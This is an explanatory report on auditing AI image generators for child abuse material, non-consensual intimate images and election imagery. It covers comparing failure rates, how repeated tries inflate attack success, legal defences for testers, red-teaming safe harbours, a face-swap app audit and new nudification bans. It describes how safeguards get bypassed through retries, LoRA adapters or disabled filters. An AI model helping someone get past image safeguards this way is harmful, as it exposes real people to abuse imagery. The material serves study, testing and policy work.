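Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, set two conditions in January 2026 for comparing failure rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing, with the same definition of harm, similar requests and the same way of counting success. The second, measurement validity, requires that the requests and judge used in the test capture what the tester means to measure. They compare a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. Researchers who test AI systems have made similar comparisons. In one published comparison of two attacks on a text model, the first succeeded on 89 percent of requests with 392 tries at each, while the second succeeded on 31 percent with one try at each.

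Audit results can mislead when the test prompts don't break the rules they are meant to break. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten published prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. Someone testing election images could make the same mistake by counting satire or ordinary campaign art as a failure.

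Trying each request more times can by itself raise the measured success rate from 4 percent to about 40 percent. Suppose a tester sends 100 prohibited requests to an image generator once each and gets four prohibited pictures, a rate of 4 percent. A second tester sends each request 13 times and counts it as a success if any of the 13 pictures is prohibited. If every try has a 4 percent chance of producing a prohibited picture, the second tester should expect a rate of 1 − 0.96^13, or about 41 percent.

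This formula overstates the second rate when some requests succeed more easily than others, as may have happened with Llama 2.

| How the 100 requests behave | One try | Best of 13 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds 4% of the time | 4% | 41% | 87% |
| 40 succeed 10% of the time, 60 never do | 4% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 always succeed, 96 never do | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Three generators with the same published rate could therefore give a persistent abuser very different chances of success. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the result of every try at every request, so that readers can calculate either rate.

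Two figures from earlier cases fail the first condition. The 78 percent from the Hugging Face audit is a share of editing tools, while the 0.52 percent for OpenAI's Sunburst model is a share of sexual requests to a single system. Sunburst is very probably the safer of the two, but not by the factor of 150 that dividing one figure by the other would suggest.

### A rule for moving a result

Someone who has a result from one setting and needs an answer for another can proceed in three steps:

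1. List every layer between the user and the picture in both settings, and mark those that differ.
2. For each difference, write down which way it could move the violation rate.
3. If all the differences push the same way, use the old result as an upper or lower limit. If they conflict, or if the direction of any of them is unknown, retest a sample in the new setting.

Test results are easier to carry over from an API to a product when the layers the product adds can only block. For a fixed set of requests, an extra filter can't increase the number of prohibited pictures. But a layer that changes the request, the instructions or the model can raise or lower that number.

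| What differs in the new setting | Effect on the violation rate per request |
|---|---|
| An extra filter on requests, uploads or finished pictures | Down or none |
| A filter that is missing or relaxed | Up or none |
| A chat model that can refuse but passes requests on unchanged | Down or none |
| Prompt rewriting or different hidden instructions | Unknown |
| Earlier messages in the same chat | Unknown; sharply down after a refusal in DeVilling's test |
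| A different checkpoint, or an added LoRA adapter | Unknown |
| More tries before a ban | None per try, but up for the best of several |

A violation rate measured on a hosted image editor is a lower limit for a local copy that has the same weights but no filters, because removing the filters raises the rate. That limit no longer holds if somebody has trained the copy further. It is harder to carry results over from an image API to a chat app, since the chat model may refuse some requests and rewrite others. Testers can determine the net effect on the violation rate only by retesting in the app.

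A small retest can detect a large change but not a modest one. Suppose an API audit found violations in 40 of 1,000 requests, and a tester sends a random 100 of those requests to the app. If none produces a violation, the app's rate is probably lower, because a rate of 4 percent would give that result less than 2 percent of the time. If four produce violations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 percent, so the app's true rate could be half or double the API's.

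Retesting only the 40 requests that worked would make the app look safer than it is, because some of them would fail just by chance if repeated, even through the API. It would also miss any request that fails through the API but succeeds in the app. A better plan is to retest all 40 together with a random sample of the other 960, and weight the two groups by their size. The retest should also include harmless requests, because DALL-E 3 refused nearly three times as many of them in ChatGPT as through its API.

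## What the law and terms of service let independent testers do

Retesting a sample of requests in a new setting is straightforward when every picture it could produce is lawful, but a tester who asks an image generator for CSAM and gets it may have committed a serious crime. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that this is true even if the tester creates the picture inadvertently. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, notes that UK law forbids generating or possessing CSAM by any method, so using a provider's server instead of one's own computer doesn't remove the legal risk. Testers could be sure of making nothing illegal only if they already knew the model would refuse every request, which is what the test is meant to find out.

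Auditors normally save every output so that others can check the scoring, but saving a CSAM image means possessing it. Intimate images of adults pose a similar problem in England and Wales, where creating one without consent is a crime even if the creator never shares it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concludes that the law blocks companies from testing for such material, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they do, so they can't tell when their safeguards fail.

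### The British testing defence

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, create a defence for authorised testers. These testers could investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool, such as an adapter found on a model hub, to produce prohibited material. They could also test whether a general-purpose model can produce it.

The defence can cover only the offences listed in section 112. For England and Wales, these include making or possessing indecent pictures of children, creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent, and asking someone else to create one. They also include possessing a generator built for CSAM, a new offence under the same Act, so an authorised tester could keep the file being tested. The England and Wales list omits the Act's similar offence for generators of intimate images, and the Northern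 Ireland list has no intimate-image offence. The minister can amend the lists by further regulations.

The Act doesn't specify who the testers will be. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the memorandum adds government departments. Neither document mentions universities or journalists, but the Act doesn't exclude them.

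The minister can choose testers without a vote in Parliament. The regulations may let the minister attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They may also make it a crime to breach the conditions. The government has promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing. Fees could matter to independent testers because a small charity can afford them less easily than a large developer.

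Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. In November, Mai and colleagues, three of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote that the government had not yet implemented the defence. The minister appears to have made no regulations by early December, so nobody can rely on the defence yet.

Even when it applies, the defence will remove only the threat of prosecution. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), the government presented it as a way for technology companies to find weaknesses in their own models. Section 111 doesn't require companies to run such tests or let anyone else run them. An authorised outsider could download an open-weight model and start testing it, but would still need the provider's agreement to test a hosted model in ways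 its terms forbid.

### No exemption in the United States

Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in the United States, at federal or state level, for either CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

American testers may also find it hard to tell which synthetic pictures of children are illegal. In 2002 the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene synthetic depictions. Courts judge obscenity by asking whether an image appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that this judgment depends on context, so nobody can make it from the picture alone. A researcher therefore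 can't write a scoring rule that reliably separates lawful from criminal outputs, or know in advance which kind a prompt will produce.

Federal law is less strict about images of adults. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 criminalises distributing non-consensual intimate images but not creating or possessing them, although some states go further. A tester who generated a nude image from a stranger's photograph and showed nobody might break no federal law. Making the image would still wrong the person in it, and Mai and colleagues regard generating a new image as a fresh victimisation in itself. A careful researcher would look for an alternative to generating such images even where the law doesn't require one.

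### When a lawful picture stands in for an unlawful one

Researchers usually test with proxies, using adult nudity or harmless pictures of children in place of CSAM, and consenting adults in place of NCII victims. AI Forensics used a picture of an AI-generated woman to test Hugging Face's editing tools, and Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a proxy to test whether filtering training data had worked.

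The case for a proxy is strongest for nudification. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented, so a model that makes a nude image from a consenting volunteer's photograph will very probably do the same with a stranger's. The main exception is a famous person, whom a hosted service might recognise and protect.

The case is much weaker for CSAM. Mai and colleagues say results may not carry over because a model's weights may represent the real material differently from the proxy, and because offenders may customise models in ways the proxy experiment doesn't imitate. Researchers could then overstate how well a safeguard or detector works, or miss an important way it can fail.

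Tests that use adult content can underestimate or overestimate protection against CSAM. If a hosted service permits adult nudity but strictly blocks sexual images of anyone who looks under 18, a test with adult nudity would suggest that the service has no protection, even though it might stop nearly every request for CSAM. A detector trained to recognise adapters for adult pornography might do very well in its own tests and still miss adapters trained on CSAM.

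Testing a model on each concept separately has some theoretical support. Mai and colleagues cite a study of diffusion models in which the ability to combine concepts depended on the product of the abilities to draw each one, and emerged once the model had learned each reliably. A model that draws each concept well may therefore be able to draw a prohibited image that combines them. But the study used a simple synthetic task, and nobody has established that the result holds for abuse images or for a model with several adapters attached.

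Mai and colleagues want authorised organisations to repeat proxy tests on real material under section 111. For example, an authorised tester could run both versions of a test on 20 models and publish only how closely the results agreed. If the results agreed closely, researchers without authorisation, including those in the United States, could use the proxy with more confidence. If the results agreed only for unmodified models, researchers would know not to rely on the proxy for adapters.

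### Examining a model without making pictures

Some methods avoid the legal problem by examining the model instead of its output. Mai and colleagues describe two that could help a hub screen adapters when people upload them.

In Gaussian probing, a researcher feeds random noise through a model with the adapter attached and records the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. The researcher then runs a classifier on these numbers to assess whether the adapter specialises in prohibited material, without generating an image.

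The second method uses images of subjects that a model isn't expected to draw. The researcher calculates how badly each model reconstructs each image (the reconstruction loss) and looks for outliers. An unusually low loss could mean that someone has trained the model on that subject.

Mai and colleagues give no error rates for either method. The near-perfect results in *Evaluation without Generation* came from a controlled set of adapters and may not hold for those in circulation. The hub Civitai had about 221,000 adapters in January 2025, so a tool that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones would raise about 2,200 false alarms. Human reviewers could check that many, but a hub could hardly justify deleting files based on the tool's results alone.

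These methods also recognise categories of content rather than particular people. A woman who suspects that an adapter reproduces her likeness can't use them to confirm it, and generating samples to check could create new intimate images of her. Mai and colleagues cite research that partly reconstructed a person's face from an adapter's weights, and suggest that a hub might one day compare a reference photograph with the weights directly.

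Another approach, membership inference, tests whether a particular image was in a model's training data. It works better on small adapters that have learned a few images too closely, as many abusive adapters have. But the investigator must already know which image to look for, and current methods don't consistently reach the very low false-positive rates a prosecution would require.

These methods look for signs of specialisation or of particular training data, and they don't measure a violation rate. A general-purpose editor, like most of those that complied in AI Forensics' test, can undress people in images without showing either sign. The methods also require the model file, so outsiders can't use them on a hosted service without the provider's help.

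Publishing a good detector is risky because makers of abusive models can study it and adapt. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the affected company privately and waits for a fix before publishing. Mai and colleagues doubt that this will work for generative AI. No organisation coordinates such reports, and an undressing service that learns of a weakness in a detector has an incentive to exploit it. They leave open whether researchers should publish detectors or share them only with vetted organisations.

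### Terms of service, bans and the safe-harbour proposal

The provider is the main obstacle to a lawful proxy test of a hosted service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms and enforcement companies use against misuse also discourage good-faith research. Red-teaming looks like abuse because testers send prohibited requests and keep trying after a refusal. Researchers fear that a company will close their accounts or take legal action against them.

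Account bans can make it almost impossible to measure how often prohibited requests get through. Suppose a service blocks 98 percent of them and closes an account after five blocks. Estimating the 2 percent that get through to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 requests. Each account would last for only about five, so the tester would need roughly 150 accounts, and opening them would probably break the terms again. A rate limit of 50 pictures a day would spread the 750 requests over 15 days, during which the provider may change the model.

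Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits by the company, provided they follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. A company could, for instance, let an independent body such as a university vouch for researchers in advance, and could explain any suspension and offer a fair appeal.

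A company can exempt testers from its own terms of service, but not from criminal law. The permission a tester needs therefore depends on both the material involved and how the tester accesses the generator.

| What the tester tries to produce | Local copy of an open-weight model | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful proxy | Nothing beyond the model's licence | Terms that allow the test, or the provider's agreement |
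| Prohibited material in the UK | Authorisation, once regulations exist | Authorisation, and the provider's agreement if its terms forbid the test |
| CSAM in the United States | No exemption available | No exemption available |

A safe harbour would help most with tests of adult nudification and election images on hosted services, where testers can use lawful proxies and the provider's terms are the main barrier. It would not help anyone testing directly for CSAM.

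### How much access an audit needs

Even a tester who keeps their account sees only the product's outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and they distinguish several levels of access.

| Level | What the auditor can do or see |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and examine the outputs |
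| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as certain activations |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis or further training on the model, without being able to copy its weights |
| White-box | Examine, train and copy the whole model |
| Outside-the-box | See information about the system, such as its training data, code, deployment and internal test results |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons for giving auditors more than black-box access. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible requests, so they must guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures. They also can't study the filters separately from the model. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to those particular requests without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and use further training to look for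 harmful abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal.

Companies have disputed the argument that black-box access is insufficient. In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. But even if black-box access is insufficient, that doesn't imply that white-box access could replace it. Black-box tests of hosted image generators have the advantage of measuring the whole product, including its filters, as users experience it. An auditor who examined only Grok's weights would have learned little about why its app and its account on X behaved differently in January 2026.

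Open weights give everyone white-box access. Researchers can examine the same weights years later, repeat each other's experiments exactly, and measure what further training does to a safeguard. But researchers don't automatically get outside-the-box information, such as the sources of FLUX.2's training data, and the weights don't record what people have made with them.

The provider of a hosted generator holds the records needed to estimate misuse exposure and decides who sees them. A table of how many abusive requests arrived and how many succeeded could be more useful than a copy of the weights.

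### Access by agreement

Governments and companies have so far relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. Casper and colleagues report that by early 2024 some developers had given outside auditors black-box access, and OpenAI had set up a network of external red-teamers. Black Forest Labs went further by letting Cinder test unreleased checkpoints of FLUX.2. In each case, the company decides who takes part. Longpre and colleagues consider such programmes a poor substitute for independent research because they include too narrow a range of people, offer too little funding and aren't independent of the company's interests.

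The British government has also preferred voluntary measures. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute and Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, published recommended practices for preventing AI-generated CSAM. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would make them mandatory, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Voluntary access can be fragile, as events in autumn 2026 showed. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the Institute before release, but it had dropped that request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The dispute concerned advanced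 AI models in general rather than image generators specifically, but an image auditor who depends on a company's goodwill could lose access just as suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the audit.

In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing of advanced models, Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

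That is a serious concern for models that companies can withhold from a country. It applies less to open-weight models that are already public, which a regulator could test without anyone's cooperation. The two kinds of model might therefore need different rules, with hosted services required to grant access and money set aside for testing downloaded files.

### Why companies restrict testers, and the replies

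Companies have good reason not to let everyone test freely. An abuser could pose as a researcher, and a general promise never to suspend researchers would encourage this. Checking credentials in advance would prevent much of it, especially if the company could still suspend accounts and an independent reviewer settled disputes. A strict ban on testing may deter honest researchers more than anyone else, because people who intend to abuse a service are unlikely to be deterred by its terms.

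A second worry is that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that a company can offer de facto white-box access through a special API, or let auditors work on its machines in a secure room. Contracts can also set legal penalties for leaks, as they do for auditors in other industries. These precautions cost money, and they suit a few professional auditors better than hundreds of academics.

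User records need the most protection, because prompts and uploaded photographs can identify both the user and the person pictured. But estimating misuse doesn't require releasing them. An auditor could write the counting rules and check a small sample on the provider's premises, and the provider could then publish only totals: how many requests its filters judged abusive, how many of those produced a picture, and how many attempts came from the same account. The auditor would still need legal authority to view any CSAM in the sample, which in Britain would mean waiting for regulations that cover this kind of checking.

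## Face-swap apps and the new bans on undressing tools

Testers can find some missing safeguards without a provider's help. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 phone apps using ordinary accounts, eight AI-generated pictures and $1,057 of subscriptions. Of these apps, 109 put a face on a nude body in every attempt. England and Wales, Minnesota and the European Union adopted laws in 2026 against tools that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A test like this could help prove a breach of some of those laws but would prove little under others.

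### Four pairs of pictures

A face-swap app puts the face from one picture onto the body in another. People mostly use these apps for jokes and film scenes. If the body is nude, the result is an intimate image of the person whose face was used, even though the app didn't remove clothing from a picture of them. The person whose body is shown may not have consented either.

Daffalla and colleagues searched Apple's App Store and Google Play for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They tested only apps that let the user supply both pictures, because someone who wants to target a particular person needs that feature. Of the 265 apps they left out, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 offered only the developer's own pictures as bodies, and 33 worked only on video, live camera images or group photographs. Most of the others were no longer in the store or didn't work.

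Each test pair had a picture of a clothed person, whose face the app would use, and a picture of a nude body. The four pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin, since earlier research had found that nudity detectors work better on some people than on others. The researchers generated the clothed people with FLUX.2 and took the nude bodies from a website of AI-generated pornography. They used reverse image searches to reduce the chance that a picture showed a real person. They decided against paying consenting models because an app's developer might have kept and reused their pictures.

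The testers acted like ordinary users and didn't try to get around any safeguard.

| Result | Nude swaps that worked | iPhone apps | Android apps | All apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | All four | 68 | 41 | 109 |
| Partly safe | One to three | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Safe | None | 10 | 20 | 30 |

If an app gave only a vague error, the testers tried again with clothed bodies and counted the error as a refusal only if that swap worked. They counted one app as failing even though it blurred the private parts, because the picture was still mostly nude. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures but made the swap anyway.

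"Unsafe" here means an app has no working check for nudity. No app can determine from two pictures whether the people in them agreed to the swap, so the 30 safe apps presumably block nude swaps even when the adults pictured have consented.

One pair of pictures would not have been enough to test the 16 partly safe apps. Reface, the most popular app in the study, has more than 100 million installs on Android and failed only on the pair showing a man with darker skin. Eight of the 16 apps let through only pairs with dark skin, while three let through only pairs with light skin. Daffalla and colleagues connect this with known bias in detectors, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time.

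Google requires apps that generate content with AI to block restricted content, while Apple has no such rule. Despite Google's rule, 59 percent of the Android apps were unsafe, compared with 80 percent of the iPhone apps. Daffalla and colleagues suggest the difference in rules as one reason for the gap. The two stores also offer different apps, which could explain some of it.

### Innocent descriptions

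Apple and Google have removed some apps that advertise undressing. None of the 155 apps in the audit mentions undressing in its store description, so removing every app that advertises it there would have left all 109 unsafe apps available.

Daffalla and colleagues looked for other warning signs and found none that distinguished unsafe apps from safe ones. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Terms of service forbade explicit content in 33 percent of the unsafe apps and 37 percent of the safe ones, which is not a meaningful difference. Many app descriptions suggest swapping faces with celebrities (63 apps) or friends and family (45 apps), but these are also the usual harmless uses.

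They therefore recommend that stores regularly test a sample of image apps. Subscriptions for their own audit cost about $7 per app tested, so a store's main expense would be staff time. Developers could also prevent most of these swaps, because most of the apps appear to be hosted services, whose operators could check each picture before returning it. Of the 98 privacy policies that mention face data, 81 describe processing it on a server and 17 on the user's phone.

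### Websites that sell undressing

Dedicated nudification services are much easier to recognise. Ding and colleagues describe an early one, DeepNude, which had more than 95,000 active users in 2019 and couldn't undress men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women. The nudification industry is now worth many millions of dollars. Daffalla and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of 20 nudification websites, in which Gibson and co-authors found that people with no technical skill could easily locate the undressing features.

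Mai and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 40 million unique visitors a month to nudification websites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the leading sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU. Comparing these totals can't establish whether the audience changed in size, because the first counts people and the second counts visits. Neither measures how many pictures the sites made.

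### What each law requires someone to prove

In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 created offences covering generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Mai and colleagues explain that both definitions depend on what somebody intended the generator for, so a generator isn't covered just because it can make such images. Two American states have similar rules. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, and Tennessee covers tools designed for making CSAM.

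HF 1606, which Minnesota passed in April 2026, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, software or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, doing it for them, or advertising such a service. The law applies based on what the service does, whatever its maker intended. It exempts services that require users to apply substantial technological or artistic skill of their own.

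*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the EU's AI Act to ban two kinds of system. The first is intended to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The second produces such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse. Someone who merely uses a system breaks the ban only by making such material with it.

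The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added the ban during negotiations in 2026, after the Grok episode, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

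The EU ban covers a picture of an adult only if it is realistic and shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show neither, so many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis would fall outside it, though other laws might apply to them.

### Weights, hubs, Spaces and apps

Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions under the English or American laws on generators, and the EU ban is only days old, so the table gives likely readings of these laws.

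| Who provides the tool | England and Wales | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releasing general-purpose weights | Probably no breach | Probably exempt if users need real skill | Possible breach if safeguards are inadequate |
| Hub offering other people's files | Possible breach for files made for abuse | Probably exempt for downloads, but not for advertising undressing | Uploader more likely to be responsible than the hub |
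| Space for general photo editing | Probably no breach | Breach if it undresses people on request | Probable breach if nothing stops it doing so |
| General consumer app | Probably no breach | Breach if it undresses people on request | Probable breach if nothing stops it doing so |

A Space or app that somebody built for making NCII could break all three laws.

The EU rule is hardest to apply to developers that release model weights. The AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, so a developer might argue that weights alone aren't covered. But the regulation's preamble mentions open-source releases in discussing which corrections are reasonable, which suggests that lawmakers expected the rule to cover at least some of them. The preamble also lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards. Black Forest Labs used similar measures for FLUX.2, and their effects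 remain in downloaded copies of the model.

The developer's responsibility may then depend on what counts as "significant technical modification". Retraining a model for days probably counts, but adding a ready-made LoRA adapter takes only a download and a few clicks, and switching off an optional filter may take less. If a court considered the adapter or the filter change insignificant, a developer would have to anticipate it, and few open-weight models have safeguards that could still work afterwards.

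It is hard to decide whether a Space's author or Hugging Face is responsible for it. A court in Minnesota could find that both control the service. The EU preamble suggests that providers who keep control through a platform or web interface could also monitor and report misuse. It doesn't say which of the two is the provider of a Space.

American state laws against creating intimate images raise a similar problem. Ding and colleagues point out that several of them don't clearly define the "creator", who could be the user, the app maker or the model's developer.

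It may also be unclear whether the bans cover face-swap apps. The EU regulation exempts edits, such as a new background, that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts already in a picture. An app maker could argue that this exemption covers a swap onto a body that was already nude, but the argument looks weak because the swap generates a nude picture of somebody who wasn't in the original. In Minnesota, the outcome depends on whether a court regards such a swap as nudifying, as Mai and colleagues do.

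### Evidence an audit could provide

Evidence under Minnesota's law is the simplest to collect, because a tester needs only one successful result and a record of everything the user had to do. If the user needed only two uploads and a tap, the exemption for skilled users can hardly apply. For software that people run at home, the tester would also need to record the installation, the choice of model and any settings. A court would then have to decide whether those steps require substantial skill.

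The EU rule on missing safeguards requires a reproducible result, so a single successful nude swap isn't enough. Four successes out of four are good evidence. If a filter stopped half of all nude swaps and each result were independent, all four would get through only about 6 percent of the time. A filter that stopped nine in ten would let all four through once in 10,000 sets of four.

A partly safe app is harder to judge because the regulation sets no maximum violation rate. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently less likely. An auditor could send the same lawful test pictures to the app and to several well-protected competitors, and compare how often each fails. Since providers must correct reported misuse, the auditor could also report a failure to the app's maker and repeat the test a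 month later.

The results Daffalla and colleagues published in May can't show that any app broke a rule that took effect in December. A regulator would need to test the apps as they now work for people in the EU.

In England and Wales, the same 109 results would establish what the apps can do but provide little evidence of why anyone made them. Mai and colleagues expect prosecutors to rely on context, such as a model's advertising, where it circulated, and the prompts and filenames stored with it. They also propose two technical measures, propensity (how readily a model makes abusive material compared with other material) and uplift (how much a tool adds to what people could already do).

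Suppose a model produces nudity for 2 of 100 neutral prompts, but for 70 of them after someone attaches an adapter. That would be strong evidence that the adapter's maker specialised it in nudity. But an adapter for lawful adult pictures could give the same result, so a prosecutor would still have to connect it with a real person who hadn't consented. No one yet knows how to show from the weights that someone trained a model on a particular person in combination with nude imagery. Generating pictures to find out could be an offence until the testing defence takes effect.

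### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal law in the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, deals with what people do with the pictures. It makes distributing NCII a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to respond to a valid removal request. Platforms must also take reasonable steps to find exact copies of the picture. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty.

Daffalla and colleagues think this duty probably doesn't apply to app stores or to the apps they tested, because neither publishes users' pictures. Proof that an app makes nude swaps would therefore not show a breach. That would take a dated removal request and evidence that the picture was still online 48 hours later. The duty can help a victim once a picture is on a social network, but not when a classmate makes a picture and shows it to others on a phone.

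### Objections and replies

Critics of bans on undressing tools can point out that ordinary photo editors have the same abilities. Filling in part of a picture can replace clothes with skin, but people also use it to remove strangers from holiday photographs. A ban on every tool that can undress someone would cover much of the image-editing industry. Mai and colleagues add that testing each ability separately can mislead, because filling in part of a picture may bring back nudity that a developer had trained the model not to produce.

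The EU's lawmakers tried to avoid this by requiring safeguards and leaving developers free to build the underlying abilities. The regulation's preamble also protects uses such as trying on clothes and medical imaging, provided the person explicitly consents to any exposure of intimate parts. Explicit consent isn't required from patients who can't give it. The final text is close to the position AlgorithmWatch took during the negotiations. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) opposed holding companies responsible for every conceivable use of a product, but supported banning systems that lack reasonable safeguards.

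The face-swap audit supports the claim that such safeguards are practical, because 30 apps blocked all four nude swaps. But Daffalla and colleagues didn't measure how often those apps block harmless pictures, such as swimwear photos or classical paintings.

The objection to the English approach is that purpose is hard to prove from a file. Police might find a general editing model and an adapter that reproduces one woman's face. Each has innocent uses and is not an abuse generator on its own, but together they can make NCII of her. A maker who knows the law can also leave out any description that would reveal an abusive purpose. Supporters can answer that this difficulty protects people who build general tools, and that the worst services make their purpose obvious because they have to attract customers. This is a good answer for undressing websites, but it has little bearing on any of the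 109 unsafe face-swap apps.

Minnesota's exemption for skilled users protects photo editors and artists, but it may also protect the software used by skilled abusers, such as those who fulfil other people's requests on 4chan. However, most people who want fake nudes don't have those skills, so a law that closes the easy-to-use services could still stop many of them.

American laws on tools also face a constitutional objection. Much explicit imagery is lawful, and Daffalla and colleagues warn that courts might rule that bans on software, or even a duty to install filters, violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They expect Minnesota's law to be an early test. They also suggest suing app makers under existing law. A statute known as Section 230 usually shields online services from liability for what users create, but a court denied that protection to a flat-sharing website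 that required users to state discriminatory preferences. An app whose design and marketing encourage abuse might lose that protection too.

Many developers are also beyond the reach of the bans. Only three of the 70 Android apps came from the United States, while 13 came from India and ten from China. Daffalla and colleagues therefore expect more from Apple and Google, which can remove an app wherever its developer is based.

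The EU faces the same difficulty with websites. Research for Green members of the European Parliament, reported by NewsIreland.EU, found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online there on the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban. The only one that seemed to be offline was subject to Estonian law. Few of the largest sites had closed in anticipation, though a first-day count can't show whether the ban will work. Blocking the sites only within the EU would affect about a sixth of their visits.

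The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. It is also consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the Commission publishes the final version, the makers of general editing tools won't know exactly which safeguards it considers adequate.
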